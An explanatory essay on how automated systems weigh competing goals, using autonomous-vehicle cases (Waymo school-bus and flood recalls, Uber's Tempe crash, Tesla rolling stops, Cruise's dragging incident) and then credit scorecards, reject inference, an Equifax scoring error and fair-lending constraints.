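In a letter that NHTSA later published, the Austin Independent School District in Texas listed 19 violations recorded by its buses' cameras since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. The update didn't reach every car until November 17, so some of those five may have involved cars running the old software, and they don't show that the fix had failed. But the district had counted a 20th incident by early December, and others followed in January.

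The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On November 24, Topka (2025), an official in NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. The district was still making the request in January, according to Education Week. Waymo would have lost fares by pausing at those hours, and its passengers would have been somewhat inconvenienced, but the pause would have protected the children whatever the cause of the remaining incidents.

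Waymo preferred to compare its cars with human drivers. It said the November update had made them better than people at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its safety board also considered how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on a recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes six vehicles passing one stopped bus in Austin on the morning of January 12. Five had human drivers, and the other was a Waymo car that had stopped correctly but then moved off because a remote assistance agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

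Texas law makes stopping for the school bus a constraint, so each violation is a failure. If the software only has to do better than human drivers, it can pass some buses illegally and still succeed, as long as it does so less often than they do. Beating the human rate might well reduce injuries, but a bus driver deciding whether to let a six-year-old step down needs to know what the car in front will do, and she can't predict that from an average.

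On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy has worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo reported the fix complete. The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

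Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but this is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school followed the update. If, for example, 45 of 100 incidents came before the fix and 55 after it, the rate would have fallen from about 22 a month to about 6. Nobody outside the agency and the company can calculate the real rates, since NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a news site's reading of the filing. The same article includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That isn't strong evidence either, because the first incident in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation.

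The causes of these failures matter more than their number. If cars kept moving off because they put traffic flow first, the remedy did not fix the priorities it was meant to fix. If they missed a stop arm, or acted on a wrong answer from a remote agent, the remedy may have corrected the priorities as Waymo described but been too narrow. NHTSA has not yet reported which of these happened.

### Slowing down for a flood

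Another recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as a failure to stop for such water on faster roads, where the car could go out of control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

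Waymo's software detected the water but let the car drive on into it, so the likely fault was in how the software ordered its priorities, or in its threshold for treating water as impassable. Waymo did not explain why the problem was confined to faster roads. Possibly, because stopping in fast traffic invites a crash from behind, the software may have needed more certainty about the flood before it would stop. If so, the goal of avoiding a rear-end crash conflicted with the goal of avoiding the flood, and slowing down was a poor compromise because a slower car can still float.

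Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and weather in which a fast road might flood. This temporary fix left the driving software's priorities unchanged while the company worked on a permanent fix. The Austin school district had been asking for the same kind of restriction on time and place.

### Uber's one-second delay

Carmakers and software companies had made similar mistakes before. In the best documented case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

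The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

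At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software finally recognised that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to wait a second before acting. Uber had found that its test cars often detected emergencies that weren't there, and it didn't want them to brake violently or swerve each time. The engineers therefore added a delay, called action suppression, during which the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. After the delay, the car would brake fully if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

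That last rule is hard to defend because it made Uber's software act as if braking could do little good once a crash couldn't be entirely prevented. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 39 mph, or 17.4 metres per second, covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow it at 7 m/s², it reaches the end of those 21 metres at about 9 m/s, roughly half its original speed. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at that speed.

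Uber's software wrongly put avoiding false alarms ahead of protecting a person in the road. Its perception was also at fault. With perfect perception, the car would have recognised a pedestrian in its path several seconds earlier, and the one-second delay in braking would have made no difference. But the delay was the wrong way to deal with perception this poor. Frequent false alarms were a hazard, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Uber relied on the operator to watch the road, but the software gave her no warning while it was suppressing the brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board listed her distraction by her phone first among the causes of the crash, and it also faulted Uber's assessment of the risks. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software so that it would brake even when it could only make a crash less severe.

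### Tesla's rolling stops

In early 2022, Tesla recalled a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software that it had given to some customers. The software steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and one of its functions let the car roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph. Perception played no part in the recall. According to Tesla's recall report (NHTSA 22V-037), the function operated only if it was enabled in the settings, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the software had detected no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby.

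Tesla deliberately ranked saving a few seconds, and perhaps driving more like other motorists, above the duty to stop when a junction looked empty, and the software followed that ranking. Tesla had a case for the function, since many people roll through stop signs, the conditions for using it excluded the most dangerous junctions, and the company knew of no crash it had caused. But a rolling stop is safe only if the car has detected everyone nearby, while a full stop also protects a cyclist the cameras missed. The law requires a full stop partly because drivers sometimes wrongly think a junction is empty. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 cars.

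### Pulling over with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report, 23E-086, which covered 950 vehicles. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after some types of crash and keep it in place after others. The immediate fault was one of perception. The software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

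The software also needed a rule for what to do when it couldn't determine where a person was. If blocking a lane for a few minutes does 1 unit of harm and dragging a trapped person does 10,000, the threshold formula from the first section implies that the car should stay still whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1/10,001, or about one in ten thousand. After a crash on a city street with people on foot, the chance is probably higher than that. The software should therefore have required near certainty that nobody was underneath before moving the car. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that stationary robotaxis were blocking its engines, but the benefit of a clear lane is very small compared with the harm of dragging someone. Cruise changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in such a crash.

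Cruise's account of the crash to the authorities was incomplete. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm the company hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024 in a *Report to the Boards of Directors* of Cruise and its parent companies. The firm found that in meetings with officials the day after the crash, Cruise's staff did not mention that the car had pulled over and dragged the woman. They meant to rely on a video of the crash to show this, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

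Cruise left out the few seconds after the first impact, the only part of the accident that revealed the fault in the company's priorities. Anyone who heard only about the first impact would have concluded that a human driver had caused an accident that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided.

### Are these just software bugs?

A sceptical engineer might say that talk of values makes ordinary software faults sound grander than they are. Nobody at Waymo decided that smooth traffic matters more than children. Two pieces of code interacted badly after an update, and engineers corrected the problem within weeks of finding it. Cruise's software misclassified a collision. On this view, the companies needed better testing, and debating priorities would not have helped.

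The objection is strongest where the software did not behave as its designers intended. The table separates the cases by whether the same thing would have happened if the software had perceived and predicted everything correctly.

| Case | What won | What should have won | Would it still have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | Not impeding priority vehicles | Staying stopped for the bus | Only where the car really was in another vehicle's way |
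| Waymo, flooded road | Continuing at lower speed | Stopping before the water | Probably, unless the software had judged the water shallow |
| Uber, Tempe | Avoiding false alarms | Braking for a person | No, the car would have had time to stop |
| Tesla, stop signs | Saving time | Coming to a full stop | Yes, by design |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Clearing the lane | Staying still | No, the car would have stayed put |

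Tesla's rolling stop was not a bug by any ordinary definition. The objection is largely right about the Cruise crash, where the wrong classification was a bug. But a "no" in the last column doesn't rule out wrongly ordered priorities. Designers know that no car perceives everything correctly, and they have to decide what the car should do when it is unsure. Uber's engineers knew that their software raised false alarms and chose a rule for dealing with them. The rule worked as designed, so testing the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

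Distinguishing bugs from wrong priorities matters in practice because they are found in different ways. Testers find bugs by checking whether a program does what its designers wanted, but finding a wrong priority means questioning what the designers wanted, or noticing that they never specified it. Waymo's school-bus fault seems to have been a wrong priority. One feature kept cars out of the way of buses and another made them stop for buses. Each was reasonable, and nobody noticed the conflict between them until a change in the predictions exposed it.

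The sceptic is also right that outsiders depend on the company's description. Waymo's word "prioritize" may refer to a rule that an engineer wrote or, since much of its driving software is learned, may only summarise how a trained network behaved. If it is a summary, there might be no ranking to correct. Engineers could then only retrain the network or add a check that blocks the manoeuvre, and see whether the behaviour stopped, which would make a partial fix more likely.

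Waymo doesn't always distinguish wrong priorities from failed recognition. In a June 2026 recall report on freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026), the company attributed an incident to "inappropriately prioritizing" other dangers on the freeway, to not recognising the construction zone, or to both. Stopped cars have also wrongly moved off in situations not involving school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the cause again proves to be a rule about when a waiting car may go, correcting the rule for school buses alone was too narrow a repair.

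## How a credit score turns repayment history into a lending decision

In lending, two parties make the value judgements. The score's developer chooses which outcome to predict and which facts about a person may count. The lender chooses how much risk to accept and what to charge for it.

### Building a scorecard

A scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for each of several facts, and the total is the score. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) builds two scorecards from public data on 150,000 borrowers, following the industry's usual steps.

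The first step is to define the outcome. Poretschkin's scorecards count borrowers as bad if they fell 90 days or more behind on a payment, and as good otherwise. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) instead defines a bad loan as one that fell at least 60 days behind in its first 18 months, or that the lender wrote off at any time. A good loan was never more than 30 days late. Loans that reached 31 to 59 days late and then recovered counted as neither, so the model was not trained on them.

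Next, the developer sorts each fact into bands and compares how common each band is among good and bad borrowers. In Poretschkin's data, 13.1% of good borrowers and 17.6% of bad ones had a monthly income of 2,692 or less. The band's weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these shares, ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30. Poretschkin required each band to hold at least 5% of borrowers and ensured that a higher income never lowered the score. He also discarded age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, regardless of their predictive value.

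A logistic regression then combines the facts. It assumes that

ln(odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where the odds are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting, and each x is the weight of evidence for the applicant's band. Fitting the model means finding the values of b that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

Log-odds are awkward to use, so the developer converts them to points. A common choice is that every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment:

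score = S + (20 / ln 2) × [ln(odds) − ln(O)],

where O is the odds at some base score S. Suppose a score of 600 means odds of 10 to 1, or a default risk of 9.1%. Then 620 means 20 to 1 (4.8%), 640 means 40 to 1 (2.4%), and 580 means 5 to 1 (16.7%).

The table gives part of the scorecard that Poretschkin built by hand, on a scale with the same 20-point rule.

| Fact | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
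| Payments 30–59 days late in the last two years | None | 8 |
| | One | −14 |
| | Two or more | −29 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | None | 6 |
| | One or more | −35 |
| Monthly income | Up to 3,000 | −3 |
| | 3,000–5,000 | −2 |
| | 5,000–7,000 | 0 |
| | 7,000–10,000 | 2 |
| | Over 10,000 | 5 |
| | Not given | 2 |

On this scorecard, one payment a month late lowers the score by 22 points, which cuts the estimated odds of repayment by slightly more than half. Moving from the lowest income band to the highest adds only 8 points, so no rise in income can make up for even one late payment.

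Converting to points can introduce errors. Sinay and colleagues wanted a new machine-learning score to match an existing one, on which 650 meant odds of repayment of about 4.7 to 1. The traditional straight-line conversion produced odds of 6.6 to 1 at that score. A lender that kept its old cut-off of 650 would have refused people with a default risk of about 14%, when it meant to accept risks up to 17.5%. A curved conversion came closer, at 4.3 to 1.

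### Setting the cut-off and the price

Lenders usually base the decision on the default probability that the score translates into, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The threshold rule from the first section then gives the cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $300 and a default loses it $4,700. Wrongly refusing costs $300 and wrongly lending costs $4,700, so the lender should refuse when the default risk exceeds

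300 / (300 + 4,700) = 6%.

Out of 100 applicants with a 6% risk of default, 94 repay and earn the lender $28,200 in total, and six default and cost it the same amount. A 6% risk corresponds to a score of about 613 on the scale above.

The cut-off moves with the lender's margin:

| Profit on a repaid loan | Refuse above a risk of | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 3.1% | 633 |
| $300 | 6.0% | 613 |
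| $600 | 11.3% | 593 |

The odds of repayment the lender needs equal the loss divided by the profit, so doubling the profit halves those odds and lowers the cut-off by 20 points. A lender that earns $300 on the loan approves an applicant with a score of 620, but refuses the same applicant if its own borrowing costs rise and its profit falls to $150.

This calculation doesn't directly include the borrower's gain from the loan, so it makes no difference whether the money buys a holiday or a car that somebody needs to keep a job. The gain can enter indirectly, because a person who badly needs a loan may agree to pay more for it, but people may also agree to pay more because they lack alternatives. A lender has good reasons to use its own figures, since it has to cover its losses and can't easily measure what a loan is worth to a stranger. But the resulting cut-off maximizes the lender's profit,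 which is a narrower goal than lending to everyone for whom a loan would do more good than harm.

Lenders can also charge riskier applicants more instead of refusing them. With a loss of $4,700 per default, the lender breaks even if it earns $235 on each repaid loan at a score of 620, $470 at 600 and $940 at 580. These figures leave out the defaults that a higher price can cause. On a credit card, the lender can also set a lower limit. If that halves both the profit and the possible loss, the cut-off score stays the same, but a wrong prediction costs half as much.

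### What the outcome leaves out

All these outcome definitions sort borrowers by how late they paid. The borrower from the first section who goes without heating still earns the lender the full $300, so a lender that follows the score has no reason to avoid loans that people can repay only through hardship. A developer could define a good outcome more strictly, for example as a loan that the borrower repaid without falling behind on rent or borrowing elsewhere, but this would require information from outside the loan's payment record.

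The definitions also leave out why someone missed a payment, so a job loss, a hospital stay, a billing dispute and carelessness all lead to the same label. This may not make predictions much worse if people who have fallen ill once are more likely to fall behind again. It matters more if a score should reward reliability, because then the label penalizes people for bad luck. Late payments are also used twice, first as the outcome the model learns to predict and later as information that lowers an applicant's score.

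Which borrowers count as failures depends partly on the developer's definition. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) points out that a definition broad enough to include a single missed credit-card payment catches more of the people who will default on a mortgage, but also many who won't. The time period matters too, because if the score predicts default within 24 months, a loan that defaults in the 25th month counts as a success.

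### How would refused applicants have done?

A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. In *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), Bücker reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. Because the bank had no repayment records for the applicants it refused, the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 61%, if none of them would have.

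Reject inference is an attempt to fill this gap by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The crudest method labels all of them as defaulters. Another scores them with a model trained on accepted applicants and treats those below a cutoff as defaulters. A third, called parcelling, groups refused applicants by score and assumes that each group would default somewhat more often than accepted applicants with similar scores. Other methods give more weight to the accepted applicants who most resemble the refused ones.

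Lenders often know things about applicants that don't appear in the data. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records, loan officers accept half of them after an interview, and 5% of those accepted default. If the officers learned nothing from the interviews, about 5% of the refused applicants would have defaulted too. If the officers are good judges of people, the figure might have been 20%. The bank's files look the same in both cases. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when refusal depends on unrecorded risk in this way, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

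To get around this, statisticians have looked for a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not itself influence the decision to accept, which they call a shadow variable. The earlier study of the German bank, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address. This hardly affected acceptance, but Bücker now finds that it hardly predicted repayment either. The earlier study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for good risks as for bad risks with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's reanalysis gives a range for that ratio from 1.6 to about 630,000.

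None of the bank's other 12 characteristics worked, nor did any of the six he tested in about 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, a US online lender. He argues that this was to be expected, because a lender trying to predict default will use every characteristic that helps, so anything that predicts default also affects who gets a loan. The exception is a characteristic whose effect the scorecard can't represent, for example if both very low and very high values are risky but the scorecard allows only a straight line. About two thirds of the applicants Lending Club refused had credit scores below the lowest score it funded, so there were no comparable loans to learn from for them.

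The only direct way to check whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some people regardless of their scores. The German lender Kreditech did this, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that those customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants accepted in the normal way. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used randomly approved loans to compare nine correction methods with ignoring refused applicants. Only four of the nine ranked better than ignoring them. The best, their own, reduced the share of defaulters among the people the model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. Labelling every refused applicant a defaulter raised it to 31.4%.

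Testing a score only on approved loans can also make it look much better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test put the default rate among accepted applicants at 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%. The gap is probably larger than most lenders face, because 70% of the simulated applicants were bad risks. But a lender that set its cut-off using the 1.4% figure would lose a lot of money.

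Random lending is expensive. With the profit and loss used above, 1,000 loans to people with a 20% default risk would lose the lender about $700,000 and leave 200 borrowers in default. A cheaper but partial check is to see how refused applicants repaid their other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* does this for mortgage applicants, using their later records on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit. But somebody who pays a card bill on time might still have struggled with a mortgage, and the method doesn't cover people who have no other debts.

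Lenders often have the highest refusal rates for the applicants they know least about. The German bank accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers and 6.5% of those from new ones, so it will continue to have little data on new customers unless it takes more risks on them.

### Better models and newer data

According to FinRegLab's factsheet *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), roughly half of US consumers may have trouble getting affordable credit because they have little or no credit history or struggled to pay earlier debts. Lenders have two main ways to predict repayment better for these consumers. They can use machine-learning models, which find more complicated patterns than a scorecard does, or add new kinds of data.

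In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) combined credit-bureau records with cash-flow data, which show money moving in and out of people's bank accounts, to predict how borrowers would repay accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Approvals are the share of people with a predicted default risk below 3%, a cautious cut-off typical of mainstream lenders.

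| Model | Accuracy | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 86.5% | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, with cash flow | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau data | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, with cash flow | 88.5% | 68.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the model, and cash-flow data added little. The machine-learning models also approved at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, these models approved about as many people as logistic regression did, or fewer, but rejected a larger share of future defaulters. Whether that counts as better access to credit depends on whether one thinks borrowers benefit from loans they default on.

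The study probably understates the value of cash-flow data for people without a credit history, because its sample contained few of them. Its approval rates are also limited, like those of any test on existing loans, because everyone in the data had managed to open an account somewhere. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, both large lenders, supported the work. Zhao and Cochran also had no data from a second period of normal economic conditions to test the models on, so the gains might shrink in a recession.

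Machine learning doesn't always make a scorecard much more accurate. In Poretschkin's second scorecard, an algorithm chose the bands and the facts. It scored 85.2% on the same measure of accuracy, against 85.0% for the scorecard made by hand. Both used logistic regression, so the result may not apply to more complex models, but it suggests that a developer can choose the bands by hand, and keep them easy to explain, with very little loss of accuracy.

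Making a credit model more accurate doesn't change the outcome it predicts. Bank-account data could show whether a borrower runs out of money before the end of each month, a sign of hardship that repayment records leave out, but Zhao and Cochran's models used it only to predict default. Using it to refuse loans that people could repay only by going without things they need would be a different objective, and it would reduce the lender's profit. Cash-flow data also shows the lender how people spend their money, and somebody has to decide whether a slightly better prediction is worth that loss of privacy.

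Every other kind of data involves a similar choice. Counting rent payments would help tenants who have paid on time for years but never borrowed. It could also hurt those who withheld rent because the landlord wouldn't make repairs. A developer could count only the on-time payments, so that missed rent wouldn't lower a tenant's score, but this would discard information about risk.

Buy-now-pay-later loans split a purchase into a few instalments. If these loans don't appear in credit records, a lender may approve someone who already owes more than they can afford, but if they do appear, the scorecard's other rules may penalise the borrower unfairly. For example, Poretschkin required that, among applicants with at least one loan, more open loans should never mean a lower predicted risk. Under that rule, a shopper who pays for four purchases in instalments can look riskier than one who puts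 all four on a single card, even if both owe the same amount.

VantageScore found that dropping medical debt barely affected its predictions, which made the choice easier. The choice is harder when the excluded facts do predict default, because the lender will then accept some people it would otherwise have refused. If more of them default, it will probably recover the cost through higher rates for everyone. Excluding the data therefore spreads the cost of illness across all borrowers instead of leaving it with the people who fell ill. Accuracy alone can't settle whether that is right, or how a score's errors should fall on different groups, which the law limits separately.

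### Equifax's wrong date

Wrong data can make a credit score wrong even when the value judgements behind it stay the same. On March 17, 2022, the US credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some inputs to a score depend on the date, such as whether a person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. After the change, the server calculated these inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB. Equifax had not altered the scoring models, such as FICO's, but they produced wrong scores from the wrong inputs. The error lasted until April 8.

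Equifax found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. Real scores use different scales, but on the illustrative one above, losing 25 points would lower a score from 620 to 595 and raise the apparent default risk from 4.8% to 10.6%. A lender with a cut-off of 613 would then refuse the loan. The regulator concluded that thousands of people may have received worse terms.

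With the correct date, the same system would have produced the scores its designers intended, because the outcome the scores predicted, the models' weights and the lenders' cut-offs had not changed. The remedy was therefore to correct the code and test changes properly before using them. According to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the company had put "test code" into a live scoring server. In January 2025 the regulator fined Equifax $15 million for this and for years of failures in handling consumers' disputes.

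People whose scores had been wrong also sued. Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax will pay $100 million, while denying that it broke the law. The settlement covers about 4 million people, far more than the 600,000, because it includes everyone for whom Equifax reported a wrong score or a wrong input, however small the difference. That comes to $25 each before legal fees, though only those who file a claim will be paid. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), the judge gave preliminary approval on August 17, 2026. The judge will hold a final hearing on January 22, 2027.

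Applicants had almost no chance of catching the error. Equifax did not publicly confirm it until August 2022, four months after fixing it, and denied that it had affected the information in people's credit reports, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). If the reports were unaffected, an applicant who was unexpectedly refused that spring and checked their report would have found nothing to dispute.

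## Fair-lending limits on credit models

Developers choose most of what goes into a credit score, but the law forbids some inputs. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the US Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive income from public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B, which implements the act, bars scoring models from using any of these traits except age, which a statistically sound model may use if it doesn't count old age against an applicant. Lenders have to leave race out even if including it would make the predictions more accurate.

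### Why leaving a trait out is not enough

Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 borrowers. Wherever they live, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second default. Four fifths of the first group live in the north, and four fifths of the second live in the south. A model that uses addresses but has no data on group membership will estimate the risk of default at 12% in the north and 18% in the south. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 15%, it refuses everyone in the south, 800 people from the second group and 200 from the first. In this city, an address predicts default only because it indicates which group a borrower probably belongs to.

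Deleting the address may not help, because an applicant's school or employer can also correlate with race, and a machine-learning model can combine many weak correlations. Other variables are harder to classify. Late payments predict default for reasons unrelated to race, but they are also more common among people with few savings, and savings differ between racial groups. A developer who removed every variable correlated with race would have little left to predict default with.

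Lawyers therefore recognise two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and it includes choosing a neutral-looking variable in order to keep a group out. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. (Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test, called indirect discrimination.)

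Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B applied the idea of disparate impact to credit. Someone challenging a practice had to show that it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal practice could reasonably have met that need just as well. The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. The lender could probably keep the minimum if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

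Testing whether a credit model affects racial groups differently requires data on race, which the model isn't allowed to use. Outside the mortgage market, US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. They then often divide one group's approval rate by another's.

### Earnest and Apple Card

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. According to the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for unequal effects. Earnest did not admit to breaking the law, but agreed to test its models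 and report to her office.

A college's default rate probably helps to predict whether its graduates will repay. But it describes other people's payments, so a careful borrower from a college with many defaults is penalized for what former classmates did, much like the 200 people from the first group who live in the south of the imaginary city.

New York's Department of Financial Services found no unlawful discrimination in its inquiry into Apple Card, a credit card then issued by Goldman Sachs. The inquiry began in November 2019, after the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in March 2021 that men and women with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. Spouses who share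 their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one is only an authorised user of the other's card. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

The finding depends on comparing applicants with similar records. If women less often hold accounts in their own names, this comparison leaves out the effect of that difference. Comparing all men with all women would include that effect, but would also treat real differences in risk as unfair. Investigators have to decide which parts of a credit record reflect the ability to repay and which only show whose name was on the account.

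### When groups default at different rates

Even with perfect data on who would have repaid, different measures of fairness can conflict. For example, two groups of 1,000 applicants each might have default rates of 10% and 20%. In both groups, the lender refuses 60% of the people who would default, and half of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
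| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 120 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 60 | 120 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | **6.7%** | **15%** |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the lender refuses the same share of would-be defaulters in each. But an applicant who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in the second group as in the first.

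The same thing happens with other numbers. Let d be a group's default rate, r the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses, and h the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The refused defaulters make up r × d of all applicants, so the good borrowers refused alongside them make up r × d × (1 − h)/h. Dividing by the share of good borrowers in the group, 1 − d, gives

share of good borrowers refused = r × d/(1 − d) × (1 − h)/h.

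If two groups have different default rates, and a lender catches the same share of defaulters in each, and the same share of refused applicants in each would have defaulted, then the lender must refuse a different share of good borrowers in each group. The only exceptions are a lender that never refuses a good borrower and one that never catches a defaulter. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score can be calibrated in both groups, with the same average for both groups' defaulters and the same average for both groups' good borrowers, only if the groups have equal default rates or the predictions are perfect.

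A lender could refuse fewer people in the second group so that it turned away only 6.7% of good borrowers there. If half of those refused would still have defaulted, it would refuse only 53 of the 200 defaulters and accept 147, up from 80. With the profit of $300 and loss of $4,700 from the previous section, the change would cost the lender about $293,000. It would give loans to 67 more good borrowers and to 67 more people who would default. Setting a more lenient cut-off for one protected group is in any case disparate treatment, so a lender has to look for a different model that applies to everyone.

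Another measure is the approval rate, the usual starting point in disparate-impact cases. Here the rates are 88% and 76%, a ratio of 0.86. That is above the 0.8 threshold, a rule of thumb borrowed from employment law, so a lender could pass this check while refusing good borrowers in one group more than twice as often as in the other. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure matters most. Default rates can also change, since they depend partly on wealth, job losses and the interest that lenders charge.

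### What thin credit files do

More accurate predictions make the conflict less severe, but lenders have less information about some groups than others. For example, among 100 applicants with almost no credit history, 90 might have a default risk of 4% and ten a risk of 40%. If nothing in their files distinguishes them, a calibrated score gives them all the average risk of 7.6%, and a lender using the 6% cut-off from the previous section refuses everyone. With fuller files, the lender could identify and accept the 90 lower-risk applicants.

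Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measured this problem in *How Costly is Noise?*. They linked credit records covering about 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic data, and tested how well a widely used credit score predicted default. The score was about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth than for people with higher incomes.

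Changing the model, including by letting it take group membership into account, did little to close the gap, so most of it came from the credit files themselves rather than from a model that suited the majority better. Blattner and Nelson then used an economic model of the mortgage market to simulate what would happen if scores were equally precise for every group. The difference in approval rates shrank by about half. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, since no lender has run the experiment, but it suggests that restrictions on scoring models can solve only part of the problem. Collecting better data, or lending to more people with thin files, would address the part that comes from missing information.

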